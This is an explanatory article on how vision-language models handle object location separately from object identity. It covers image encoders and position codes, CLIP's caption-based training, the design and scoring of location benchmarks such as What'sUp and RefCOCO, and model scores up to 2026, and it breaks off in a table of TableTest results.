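# Locating objects in images: a weakness of vision-language models, and how it is tested apart from object identity

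## What it means to recognise an object and to locate it

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and operate software from screenshots. The models are good at naming the objects in a picture but less reliable at reporting where they are. In *Where's the Chicken?*, Pyo and Chiang (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a puzzle picture and asked it to identify the hidden object. The model correctly identified a golden ring, but said the ring was to the right of a red doghouse when it was below the doghouse.

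One exchange with one model does not show how often this happens, or even what went wrong. The model may have had no usable information about where the ring was, located the ring but not the doghouse, or located both and produced the wrong word for the direction. A ring is also a plausible guess for what a puzzle might hide, so naming it correctly is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks.

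### Identity, position and relation

Object identity is an object's category, such as cup, and sometimes also attributes such as its colour. Image position is where the object lies in the picture frame, given as a region ("top left"), a point or a box. A spatial relation is where one object lies relative to another, such as left of it or under it. Pyo and Chiang call position the "absolute where" and relation the "relational where". Localization means stating or marking where a named object is. Much of the literature calls this "grounding", a word that also has several other meanings.

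An object's identity, its position in an image and its position relative to another object can each change while the other two stay the same. In a photograph 1,000 pixels wide, the centre of a cup might be 200 pixels from the left edge and the centre of a plate 500 pixels from it. The cup is then in the left half of the image and to the left of the plate. If both objects move 400 pixels to the right, the cup is in the right half but still to the left of the plate. If instead only the plate moves, to 50 pixels from the left edge, the cup is in the same place but is now to the right of the plate. Replacing the cup with a jar of the same size, in the same place, changes only the object's identity.

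The spatial relation between two objects can often be worked out from their positions, but the reverse is mostly not possible. The horizontal coordinates of a cup and a plate determine which is further left in the picture, whereas "the cup is left of the plate" leaves the cup's position almost entirely open. Some relations also depend on more than coordinates. "On", for example, usually implies contact. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "left of" is ambiguous when the reference object is a person or an animal, because the speaker may mean the viewer's left or the subject's own.

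Researchers often call an object's identity the "what" and its location the "where". These terms come from neuroscience, which distinguishes two pathways in the primate visual cortex. One runs towards the temporal lobe and is associated with recognising objects, and the other runs towards the parietal lobe and is associated with locating them. The terms are an analogy when applied to vision-language models, because the usual model has no such pair of pathways and carries both kinds of information in a single set of vectors.

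### From pixels to visual tokens

Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes the common design of vision-language models as an image encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector by listing its pixel values and multiplying the list by a learned matrix. A stack of layers then updates every vector with information from the others through self-attention, which forms a weighted average over all patches. The weights depend on how well each pair of vectors matches.

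Self-attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs. Shuffling the patches of an image changes only the order of the output vectors, not their values. The encoder therefore needs a position code, a signal that indicates which row and column each patch came from. In the original vision transformer, each place in the grid has its own learned vector, which the network adds to the patch's vector before the first layer. These vectors initially hold no information about the layout, so the network has to learn it during training.

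Many newer encoders use a rotary code instead. The network rotates the vectors it compares in self-attention by angles proportional to each patch's row and column, so the match between two patches depends on the offset between them. Among three families of open models, Qwen2.5-VL applies a rotary code in every layer of its encoder, InternVL3 adds a learned vector once at the beginning, and Qwen3-VL does both (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*).

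Next, a connector turns the encoder's output into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same width as the language model's word vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model whose connector is a single learned matrix. Other designs also reduce the number of vectors. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that merges each block of two by two patch vectors into one visual token. Google's Gemma 3 reduces the number further. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, then uses averaging to reduce these to a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens. Each token then represents a square 56 pixels wide. The model can report a position more precisely than that only if the averaged vectors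 retain the necessary information.

The language model receives the visual tokens as a sequence, along with the words of the question, and applies its own position codes. In Qwen2.5-VL, these codes give each visual token separate row and column numbers. InternVL3, as released, numbers the tokens consecutively, like words in a sentence, so in a 16-by-16 grid read row by row, a token's right-hand neighbour comes one place later and the token below it comes sixteen places later.

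So position information can reach the answer by several routes. The encoder mixes its own position code into the vectors, and the language model adds numbering and order. Cui and colleagues also count the content of the patches as a route, since it can hold cues to orientation. Finding out which routes a model uses requires experiments inside the network. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read a patch's position from the early layers of the encoder, hardly at all from the last ones, and again partway into the language model.

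### Why naming can succeed without position

Many image encoders learn from captions by the method of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The image encoder reduces the whole picture to one vector x, and a text encoder reduces the caption to one vector y. For image i in a batch of N pairs, training lowers the quantity

−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ],

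where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch and τ is a scaling constant. A second term does the same with images and captions exchanged. The loss falls as the picture's vector comes to match its own caption better than it matches the others.

The caption "a dog in a kitchen" is true wherever the dog stands. If the other captions in the batch are about beaches and bicycles, an encoder can match the picture to its caption by registering only the dog and the kitchen. Training would reward it for registering position only if the batch also held a caption that was wrong about position and right about everything else, such as "a dog left of a cat" for a picture in which the dog is on the right. A batch drawn at random from the web will seldom contain such a caption.

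To measure how seldom captions mention spatial relations, Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a large public collection of web images with their texts, for spatial phrases. They then checked 100 of the hits by hand, since a search for "right of" also finds "right of way". They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation visible in the image, whereas 3.2% contain the word "black". They think spatial relations are rare because people leave out what nobody asked about. "A cat and a dog" is the natural caption, while "a cat left of a dog" gives one animal a prominence that needs a reason. When annotators captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions, 8% of the captions contained spatial language under the instructions of COCO, a standard caption dataset, and 21% under instructions that asked for the positions of objects.

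A more direct test is to remove the position code and measure how much naming accuracy falls. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this with a vision transformer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using a simple classifier fitted to five examples per category. Accuracy was 64.2% with the standard position code and 61.4% without any. They call the gap large, while *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) cites the same work as evidence that the loss is minimal. Both descriptions are defensible. The gap of 2.8 points is large compared with the differences among kinds of position code, which were about 0.3 of a point. But the encoder still kept about 96% of its accuracy with no information about where any patch came from, which matters more for the present question.

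Captioning also seems to tolerate shuffling. Pyo and Chiang shuffled Qwen3-VL's visual tokens for a picture of two chicks and a cup, and the model produced nearly the same caption. This is a single example, and the encoder had already mixed position into the tokens, so it shows only that the caption did not depend on token order.

### CLIP in 2022

Two studies from 2022 made early measurements of this weakness. Ranasinghe and colleagues studied position within the image. CLIP normally compares a caption with one vector for the whole picture. They instead compared the vector at each place in the image grid with a list of labels and recorded the best match, producing a map of the labels the encoder assigns. The label for the main object regularly filled the whole map. In a picture of a bird, for example, even the background was labelled "bird".

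Ranasinghe and colleagues then changed the training. Their variant, CLIPpy, starts from encoders already trained by other methods and forms the whole-picture vector differently. CLIP uses an extra vector that gathers information from all patches, while CLIPpy takes the largest value found anywhere in the grid for each component of the vector. After training on the same 12 million image-caption pairs, the two were almost equal at naming, with CLIP scoring 46.0% on ImageNet and CLIPpy 45.3%. To test location, the researchers compared the label maps with outlines drawn by people, dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. CLIP averaged 17.5% and CLIPpy 50.8%.

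Two encoders can thus be equally good at naming objects and differ threefold in how well they locate them. In another comparison, with both versions starting from the same pretrained weights, changing how the whole-picture vector is formed raised the location score from 4.0% to 50.8% and lowered the naming score from 46.0% to 42.3%. Ranasinghe and colleagues suspect that taking the maximum works because each training step then adjusts only the places that supplied the largest values, and the easiest way to match many pictures of birds to the word "bird" is to adjust the places where the birds are.

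The map test checks whether the vector at each place in an image matches a word, which CLIP's training loss never requires. If the map labels every place "bird", the object's identity has spread across the grid, but the vectors may still hold some information about position that a language model behind the encoder might recover. Another result in the same study suggests that CLIP often names an object without isolating it. On pictures of waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, CLIP's accuracy fell from 80.2% on water to 48.1% on land, while CLIPpy's fell from 76.9% to 74.9%.

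The other study, *VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), took true descriptions of images and changed one object, attribute or relation in each to make it false. A model passes an item if it scores the true text higher than the false one, so guessing earns 50%. CLIP scored 82.8% on objects, 67.9% on attributes and 64.2% on relations. Among the relations, it scored 74.1% on actions, such as "cat catch fish" against "cat eat fish". On spatial relations, such as "cat on table" against "cat under table", it scored 49.1%, no better than guessing.

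Swapping prepositions automatically can leave a sentence that is still true, and Zhao and colleagues had to correct some unsuitable pairs by hand. But bad items cannot be the whole explanation, because OSCAR, an older kind of model that receives its image from a separate object detector, scored 72.6% on the same category. Identity scores in their results also varied with the object's position. CLIP passed 88.5% of the object items when the object was near the centre of the picture and 76.5% when it was near the margin. A model can therefore fail a question about an object in a corner because it did not recognise the object.

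These numbers are for CLIP and other models of its time, and developers have since changed what they train models on. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that a new training recipe made their encoder significantly better at localization, and Qwen3-VL builds on that encoder. The Qwen Team also trained the full model on boxes and points that mark named objects, and on phrases such as "the cup to the left of the laptop". The argument from captions therefore applies fully only to models that learn from captions alone.

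Kamath and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They gave models a choice of four spatial relations for each photograph in the What'sUp benchmark, where guessing earns 25%. Open versions of CLIP scored between 26% and 31%, and neither larger models nor more caption data improved the scores. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, scored above 98%. Google has not published what it trained Gemini on, so the comparison cannot show that better data made the difference, but it does show that models of this general design can tell left from right. The photographs show two household objects and no distractors, so they are much easier than a puzzle picture with a ring hidden in it.

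## How a question about location alone is written and scored

A location-only question names an object and asks only where it is. A model can answer incorrectly without misjudging the position, for example because the image contains two objects of that kind. It can also answer correctly without using the image. Test builders follow a few rules to prevent both problems.

In an invented test item, a photograph of a kitchen, 640 pixels wide and 480 pixels high, contains one microwave. The microwave's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around it, runs from 480 to 580 pixels across and from 190 to 290 pixels down, measured from the photograph's top-left corner. The box is 100 by 100 pixels, with its centre at (530, 240). A three-by-three grid divides the photograph into cells of about 213 by 160 pixels, and the box's centre falls in the middle-right cell.

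### Rules for writing the item

The question names the object, so a model that would have called the microwave an oven does not lose the point for using the wrong word. The model still has to recognize the object well enough to match the word to something in the picture. CLIP did this less reliably for objects near the edge.

The photograph contains only one microwave. If it contained two, the question would have two correct answers, and a model that gave the one missing from the answer key would be marked wrong. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), which introduced the What'sUp benchmark, Kamath, Hessel and Chang applied this rule to COCO-spatial, a companion test they built from existing photographs. They also required every object to cover at least 3% of the image. In the kitchen photograph that is 9,216 pixels, so the microwave, which covers 10,000, just qualifies.

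A minimum size matters because models often miss small objects. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 24 models could draw boxes around described objects. It classed an object as small if the square root of its area was under 128 pixels, which would include the microwave. One model, OFA-Large, drew an acceptable box for 40% of the descriptions of small objects and 81% of the descriptions of medium-sized objects.

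The object's centre also has to lie well inside its region. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, accepted a photograph only if the centre was inside its cell's border by at least 8% of the image, which here means 51 pixels horizontally and 38 vertically. The microwave's centre is 103 pixels from the nearest vertical border and 80 from the nearest horizontal one. He also excluded objects covering 25% of the image or more, since these spread over several cells. *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (2026) counts the cell that contains the centre as correct when an object spans several cells. This gives each object one correct answer, but a model that answers "centre" for an object whose middle is two pixels outside the central cell gets no credit, even though it is nearly right about the position.

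The answer options must be mutually exclusive. An object can be both on the right and at the top, so COCO-spatial only pairs left with right or top with bottom. The options should also differ only in position. If one caption mentions "a white microwave on the right" and the other "a microwave on the left", the model can choose by colour.

Options that nobody would choose make a question look harder to guess than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?*, therefore left out "above" and "below" when asking where a motorcycle is relative to a car. For a similar reason, they excluded questions a model could answer from general knowledge, such as whether a book is above a bus.

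Each region should be the correct answer equally often. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and if 40% of the objects in a test were in the central cell, a model that always answered "centre" would score 40%. Guessing evenly among nine regions would score about 11%. The order of the options should also vary, in case a model favours the first one, so Frontera Del Valle shuffled it for each photograph.

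### Whose left?

If the kitchen photograph also showed a woman in the middle of the room, facing the camera, "left of" would be ambiguous. The microwave would be to her right as the viewer sees it, but on her own left.

Linguists call the coordinate system behind such a description a frame of reference. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, distinguish three kinds. A relative frame uses the directions of a viewer, either the person behind the camera or someone in the scene. An intrinsic frame uses the reference object's own front and sides, and an absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north. English speakers who don't specify a frame usually mean the camera's view, but this is only a convention. Under the convention Lee and colleagues describe for Tamil, the speaker's axes turn by 180 degrees when applied to an object such as a ball,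 which reverses both left and right and front and back.

The simplest remedy is to state the viewpoint. Lee and colleagues begin some questions with "From the camera's viewpoint", and *ZoomGain* (2026) instructs the model to interpret left and right as they appear to someone viewing the image. Liu and colleagues also tell the model to imagine being a person or object in the picture, and ask questions from that viewpoint. These questions have a definite answer, but the model must also work out which way that person or object faces and turn the directions accordingly. About 60% of their items are of this kind, so a low score on their test may not be due only to a failure to locate objects.

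### One item, five formats

The microwave question can take at least five forms. The last column is based on choosing an option, or a point in the picture, uniformly at random. A point counts as correct if it falls inside the microwave's box.

| Format | Question | Correct answer | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among regions | Which of these nine regions contains the microwave? | Middle-right | 11.1% |
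| Yes or no | Is the microwave in the right half of the picture? | Yes | 50% |
| Choice of caption | "A microwave on the left" or "a microwave on the right"? | The second caption | 50% |
| Point | What are the pixel coordinates of the microwave's centre? | (530, 240) | About 3% |
| Box | What are the pixel coordinates of the microwave's bounding box? | (480, 190, 580, 290) | Close to 0% |

To choose among regions, a model must match each phrase to the part of the picture it covers. If the options are numbered, the model must also give the number of its choice.

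A yes-or-no question needs only a one-word answer, but Lee and colleagues note that language models lean towards "yes", and a model that always says "yes" gets the microwave item right. One remedy is to ask about the left half as well, and another is to compare probabilities. For models that answer in text, Kamath and colleagues (2023) turned each option into a yes-or-no question and took the option with the highest probability of "yes" as the model's choice. A general lean towards "yes" raises that probability for every option, so it mostly cancels out in the comparison.

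Choosing between two captions suits models such as CLIP, which can score captions but cannot write an answer. The captions differ by a single word, so only that word can make their scores differ. A model that gives a higher score to the caption more common on the web may choose it whatever the picture shows.

To answer with a point, the model must give a position in numbers, in the notation the examiner expects. The prompt in *Contextual Observer Grounding* (2026) therefore specifies the origin, the direction of each axis and the range of valid values in pixels. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) asks for coordinates from 0 to 1,000 in both directions, whatever the size of the image. On that scale the microwave's centre is at (828, 500). If a model gives the pixel values (530, 240) instead, the scoring program converts them to a place 339 pixels across and 115 down, in the top-centre region,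 and records a miss even though the model found the microwave. The notation can also change the score considerably when the model only has to choose from a list of positions.

A box requires everything a point does, plus the object's extent, so a model may locate the middle of a microwave exactly and still draw a poor box. The model has to determine where each edge lies, including whether the handle or the power cord belongs to the microwave. *ZoomGain* asks for a tight box around all visible parts of the object.

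### Questions that test several things at once

Many questions that look like tests of location also test other abilities. Kamath and colleagues' 2023 paper quotes one from GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, which asks whether there is a woman to the left of the person wearing a wetsuit. To answer it, a model has to find the people, recognise a wetsuit, decide who is a woman and then compare two positions. A wrong "no" could come from any of these steps. If a model got each of the four steps right 90% of the time, and any one failure spoiled the answer, it would score only 66%, well below its 90% accuracy at comparing positions.

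The researchers found that over 92% of GQA's validation questions combine several kinds of reasoning. To build a location-only version, GQA-spatial, they kept questions about one or two objects that were present in the image. They allowed a phrase like "white car" only if the attribute didn't affect the answer, for example because the image showed only one car.

Mixing abilities can also make a question easier. *Exploring Spatial Language Grounding Through Referring Expressions* (Tumu and Kordjamshidi, 2025) used CopsRef, a dataset in which 90% of the descriptions contain a spatial relation. A typical one picks out a branch to the right of a log that is behind a bear. An object detector given only the target's name, "branch" in this case, still drew an acceptable box for 56% of the items. The best model tested reached 71% with the full descriptions. The location words were therefore unnecessary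 for more than half of the items, and an overall score is weak evidence of whether a model can use them.

### Scoring a box

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a model draws the microwave's 100 × 100 pixel box at the right size but 30 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 70 × 100 = 7,000 pixels and cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,000 = 13,000 in total. The IoU is 7,000/13,000, or about 0.54, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails a threshold of 0.7.

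For a box of width w that is d pixels too far to one side, and otherwise perfect,

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

A box can therefore be shifted by a third of the object's width and still meet a threshold of 0.5. The same error of 30 pixels would give an IoU of 0.86 for an object 400 pixels wide and zero for one 30 pixels wide, so the poor performance on small objects may come partly from the scoring. IoU also penalises errors in size. A box of 150 by 150 pixels centred exactly on the microwave has an IoU of 10,000/22,500, or 0.44, and fails, although a model with the same knowledge would get full marks when choosing among regions.

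The threshold makes a large difference to the score. CogVLM-Grounding, a model trained to draw boxes, had the best results in Chen and colleagues' comparison. It passed 81.7% of items at a threshold of 0.5, 70.8% at 0.75 and 48.4% at 0.9. For a third of all items, then, its box overlapped the object enough to pass at 0.5 but not at 0.9. Those boxes are still accurate enough for someone who wants to know which shelf a cup is on.

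### Correcting for guesses

A score of 50% is poor on a yes-or-no test and respectable on a choice among nine regions. To put both on one scale, suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction s of the items and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the chance-corrected score:

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

After correction for guessing, chance performance scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. Frontera Del Valle gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, 200 photographs and asked which of nine regions, described in English, contained a named object. It was right 68.5% of the time, which corrects to (0.685 − 0.111)/0.889 = 0.65. When he gave the region and asked which of six objects was there, it was right 96% of the time, which corrects to (0.96 − 0.167)/0.833 = 0.95. The difference in the number of options therefore does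 not explain the gap between the two tasks.

*Spatial-IQ* (2026) uses this formula to compare questions with three, four and five options. *SITE* (2025) extends it to tests whose items have different numbers of options. It adds up the chances of guessing each item correctly, subtracts that total from the number of correct answers, and divides the result by the number of items minus that total. A score below zero means the model did worse than guessing, which is often a sign of a systematic mistake such as misreading the notation.

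The formula assumes that a model either identifies the correct cell or guesses at random from all of them. A model that always identified the correct column of the grid but guessed the row would be right a third of the time and get a corrected score of 0.25, even though every correct answer was partly a guess. The correction also doesn't account for priors, which are tendencies to give a certain answer whatever the image shows. In the example where 40% of objects were in the central cell, always answering "centre" would earn a corrected score of 0.33.

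### Credit only for a complete set

A stricter way to deal with priors is to photograph the same objects in several arrangements and give credit only when the model gets all of them right. What'sUp, by Kamath and colleagues, does this with sets of four photographs, which might show a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. Pair accuracy is the share of opposite pairs, such as on and under, for which both answers are correct. Set accuracy is the share of sets with all four correct. Guessing at random among the four options gets 25% of single photographs, 6.3% of pairs and 0.4% of sets right. A model that always answers "on" also gets 25% of single photographs right, but no pairs.

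On the photographs of objects around tables and chairs, BLIP-VQA, a 2022 model, scored 57.8% on single photographs, 44.2% on pairs and 1.9% on sets. If its errors had been independent, it would have scored about 33% on pairs and 11% on sets. Its scores suggest that it often got one pair in a set right and the other wrong, as would happen if it could distinguish "on" from "under" but not "left" from "right". One of the CLIP models scored 30.3% on single photographs and 0.5% on pairs, well below the 6.3% expected from guessing on pairs. This implies that the model mostly gave the same answer to both photographs in a pair.

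Other schemes ask about the same picture several times. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, describe a method that rotates the order of the options and, in its strict version, gives credit only if the model is right every time. This exposes a preference for option A but not an assumption that mugs stand on tables, because a model can choose "on" wherever it appears in the list. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) splits a question with five options into five yes-or-no questions and requires all five answers to be correct. This lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to about 3%, and a model that always says "yes" scores zero.

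Occasional errors lower all these scores sharply. If a model judges 90% of single photographs correctly and its errors are independent, it gets 81% of pairs and 66% of sets right. A low set score alone therefore does not show that a model cannot tell the relations apart.

### Finding an object without location words

The opposite control is to describe an object's appearance but not its location. Two datasets from 2016, RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, make the comparison possible. Both came from a two-player game, described in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (Yu, Poirson and colleagues, 2016). The first player saw a photograph with one object outlined and wrote a phrase to identify it. The second saw the photograph without the outline, read the phrase and clicked on the object. Each photograph contained at least two objects of the same category, so the word "giraffe" alone would not identify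 the right one.

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ contain phrases that players of a game wrote to identify objects in photographs. In RefCOCO, players could use any words, and one wrote "giraffe on left". In RefCOCO+, players could not use location words, and one described the same animal as "giraffe with lowered head". Each dataset has about 142,000 phrases for about 50,000 objects. A model receives the photograph and the phrase and draws a box, which counts as correct if its IoU (intersection over union) with the object's true box exceeds 0.5.

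Both tests therefore require a box, and they differ mainly in how the phrase singles out the object. Chen and colleagues found that CogVLM-Grounding, a model trained to draw boxes, scored 92.4% on RefCOCO, where phrases can include location words such as "on left", and 88.6% on RefCOCO+, where they cannot. A model that could draw boxes but had trouble with location words should do worse on RefCOCO. Part of the gap came from faulty items, since the researchers found errors in 14% of RefCOCO's labels and 24% of RefCOCO+'s. After they removed these, the scores were 94.6% and 91.4%, and the other models they checked, also trained to draw boxes, did better on RefCOCO too.

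The control is imperfect because the game banned location words, but players could still describe position in other ways. A program that Yu and colleagues trained on RefCOCO+ produced phrases such as "donut at 3" and "broccoli at 9 o clock", which suggests that some players had used clock positions to get round the rule. The high scores also come from fairly easy items. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ref-Adv* that many phrases in these datasets are very short and that the pictures often contain few objects similar to the target. When they wrote more complex descriptions and chose pictures with more such objects, current models scored markedly lower.

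## Photographs and drawings in which only position changes

Another way to test location separately from identity is to keep the same objects in every picture and move one of them. If all the answer options name the same objects, recognising them does not help a model choose.

### What'sUp

In 2023, Kamath and colleagues took 820 photographs for What'sUp, in 205 sets of four. In about half of the sets, the four photographs show a household object on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table, chair or armchair. In the rest, they show one object in front of, behind, to the left of and to the right of another on a black tabletop. The researchers used a tripod and kept the lighting nearly constant, so little besides the object's position changes within a set. They needed their own photographs because existing ones mostly show things in their usual places. An image search for a mug under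 a table, for example, returned no accurate picture.

For each photograph, a model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. A model that recognised every object but had no information about their arrangement would score 25%. Of the 18 models tested, BLIP-VQA did best, at 47.8%. The four CLIP-type models scored between 25.1% and 34.4%. The human score of 100% comes from 100 sampled items, for which experts judged whether the correct caption was the obvious choice. BLIP-VQA was close to human accuracy on VQAv2, a large collection of mixed questions about pictures, so a mixed test can easily hide a weakness in judging location.

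The photographs in a set show the same objects, so the objects' identities cannot explain why a model is right about one photograph and wrong about another. However, an object can be harder to recognise in some places than in others. A mug under a table, for example, may be in shadow or partly hidden.

Unusual arrangements, such as a mug under a table, are rare in training images, but they don't seem to explain the low scores. Neither object on the black tabletop has a usual place, yet 13 of the 18 models did no better there than on the furniture photographs. BLIP-VQA scored 57.8% with furniture and 37.7% on the tabletop. This comparison is rough because the tabletop sets replace "on" and "under" with "in front of" and "behind", which may be harder to tell apart in a flat picture.

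### One object in the frame

The two companion sets, COCO-spatial with 2,687 photographs and GQA-spatial with 1,451, have two captions per photograph. Some captions mention only one object and place it on the left, right, top or bottom of the image. These are the most direct tests of location in the study, because the model doesn't have to find a second object or compare positions.

The models also did poorly on COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, and most could not reliably identify which half of the picture an object was in. XVLM-COCO scored highest on both sets, answering 68.4% of the one-object questions correctly in COCO-spatial and 69.1% in GQA-spatial. Guessing would get 50% right, so its chance-corrected scores are only 0.37 and 0.38. BLIP-VQA scored about 64% on both sets, and the CLIP-type models scored between 44% and 51%. Two-object questions were not consistently harder than one-object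 questions, which suggests that comparing two positions was not the main difficulty.

The XVLM models were trained on boxes around objects as well as captions for whole images. Kamath and colleagues think this is probably why the models had the best average scores across the three sets.

### Colour as a control

The researchers tested whether CLIP can tell apart captions that differ by a word. They edited photographs of 25 objects from What'sUp to make each object red, yellow, green or blue, and had the four CLIP-type models choose among four captions that differed only in the colour. The models were right 100% of the time, compared with 31% when they chose among prepositions for objects around a table.

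One-word differences therefore did not cause the difficulty. But the colour task allows a shortcut. In an uncluttered photograph, a model can choose "red mug" over "blue mug" by detecting red anywhere, without connecting the colour to the mug. In the preposition task, a model cannot identify the right answer just by detecting what is present, because all four photographs in a set contain the same things.

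The researchers also looked at the vectors themselves. If I(x) is CLIP's vector for a photograph of x, and the difference between "on" and "under" is the same for every object, then

I(mug on table) − I(mug under table) + I(bowl under table) ≈ I(bowl on table).

They counted an analogy as successful if the result was closer to the correct photograph of the bowl than to the other three. With 25 objects and four positions, there are 25 × 24 × 4 × 3 = 7,200 such analogies. On average, 9% of these preposition analogies succeeded. The same calculation with colours, such as red mug minus yellow mug plus yellow bowl, succeeded in 61% of cases.

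Choosing one of the four photographs at random would succeed 25% of the time, so 9% is surprisingly low. This is probably because the shift from "under" to "on" is small or differs from object to object, so the result stays closest to the photograph it started from, the bowl under the table, and the analogy fails. The comparison with colour is imperfect because the colour edits left the rest of the photograph unchanged, whereas moving an object also changes shadows and what it hides. The comparison also covers only CLIP's single vector for the whole image, and the many visual tokens that a language model receives may hold more information.

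### The captions and the failed repairs

The 2023 study also made an earlier count of how often spatial prepositions appear in LAION-2B captions, whether or not they describe a visible relation. The prepositions occurred in 0.64% of captions, and in 0.22% after the researchers filtered out phrases such as "under $25". The filter removed most uses of "under", whose share fell from 0.27% to 0.01%. "To the left of" appeared in 0.0005% of captions.

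Kamath and colleagues tried several repairs based on this finding. The first corrected for the possibility that CLIP scores some captions higher regardless of the picture. For each caption, they computed its average match with a large set of unrelated photographs and subtracted that average from its score. One CLIP model improved from 47.4% to 54.0% on COCO-spatial but fell from 31.0% to 30.0% on What'sUp, so such a bias was not the main problem.

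Changing the wording helped more. "Background" occurs in 0.84% of LAION's captions, about four times as often as all the prepositions together. Two CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 52% when deciding which of two objects was behind the other. On the same photographs, they averaged 67% when the captions described one object as "in the background". So the models had some information about the arrangement that they did not use when the captions said "behind". The researchers found no other common word that could be used in this way.

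Further training on 300,000 examples like those in the companion sets raised CLIP's score from 47.4% to 63.9% on COCO-spatial and from 46.9% to 59.5% on GQA-spatial, but lowered it from 31.0% to 26.7% on What'sUp. CLIP may have learned where things usually are in ordinary photographs, since learning what "left of" means should have improved all three scores. Training on four million LAION captions that contain prepositions changed little.

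In the last attempt, the researchers added a false copy of each of those captions with the preposition reversed, so that CLIP could no longer lower its training loss while ignoring position. The loss stayed about 500 times higher than without the false captions. CLIP could narrow the choice to the true caption and its reversed copy, but could not learn which was right.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models have nearly closed the gap. *Lost in Space?*, published in January 2026, is mainly about working out how a camera moved between two photographs, but it first tests models on all three 2023 sets. In the table below, the scores for GPT-4o through GPT-5 come from that paper, and the others come from Kamath and colleagues.

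| | What'sUp (%) | COCO-spatial (%) | GQA-spatial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
| XVLM-COCO | 42.1 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| BLIP-VQA | 47.8 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 63.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.5 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.4 | 87.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

GPT-5 scores within about a point of people on all three. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored much lower than Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, so general ability does not predict these scores well. Smaller current models also do well on What'sUp. On the "on" and "under" photographs, *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports 99.94% for Qwen3-VL-8B, even before the model is retrained to correct its answer habits.

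What'sUp is therefore of little use for ranking the best models, and the 2023 results describe a weakness of older ones. However, the photographs have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. *Lost in Space?* also has new questions that ask whether a single object is on the left, right, top or bottom of an indoor photograph. GPT-5 answered 84.8% of these correctly and Qwen3-VL-32B 85.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so both have a chance-corrected score of about 0.80. These scores may be lower than those on What'sUp because indoor scenes are more cluttered. An object can also be both on the left and at the top, and without a human score it is hard to say how many errors are due to such ambiguity.

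### One scene, eight tasks

What'sUp gives every model the same kind of caption, so it shows little about how much the wording matters. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) varied the wording while keeping the pictures the same. Their dataset, TableTest, consists of computer-generated pictures of objects side by side on a table. It uses 64 objects, such as a blender, a cupcake and a telephone, and shows every ordered pair of different objects once, for 64 × 63 = 4,032 two-object pictures.

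The researchers only used models that could name the objects. InstructBLIP, Llama 3.2 and Idefics2, three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, each identified at least 96% of the objects when shown them one at a time. What'sUp has no such direct check of identity. The models then did eight tasks with each picture that all depend on knowing which object is on the left. As a control, they did the same tasks with a written description of the scene in place of the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models on six of the tasks. Guessing would give 50% on the first four.

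| Task | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement is true | 86 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Choose a true statement from four | 86 | 93 | 84 | 95 |
| Choose a false statement from four | 44 | 85 | 43 | 86 |
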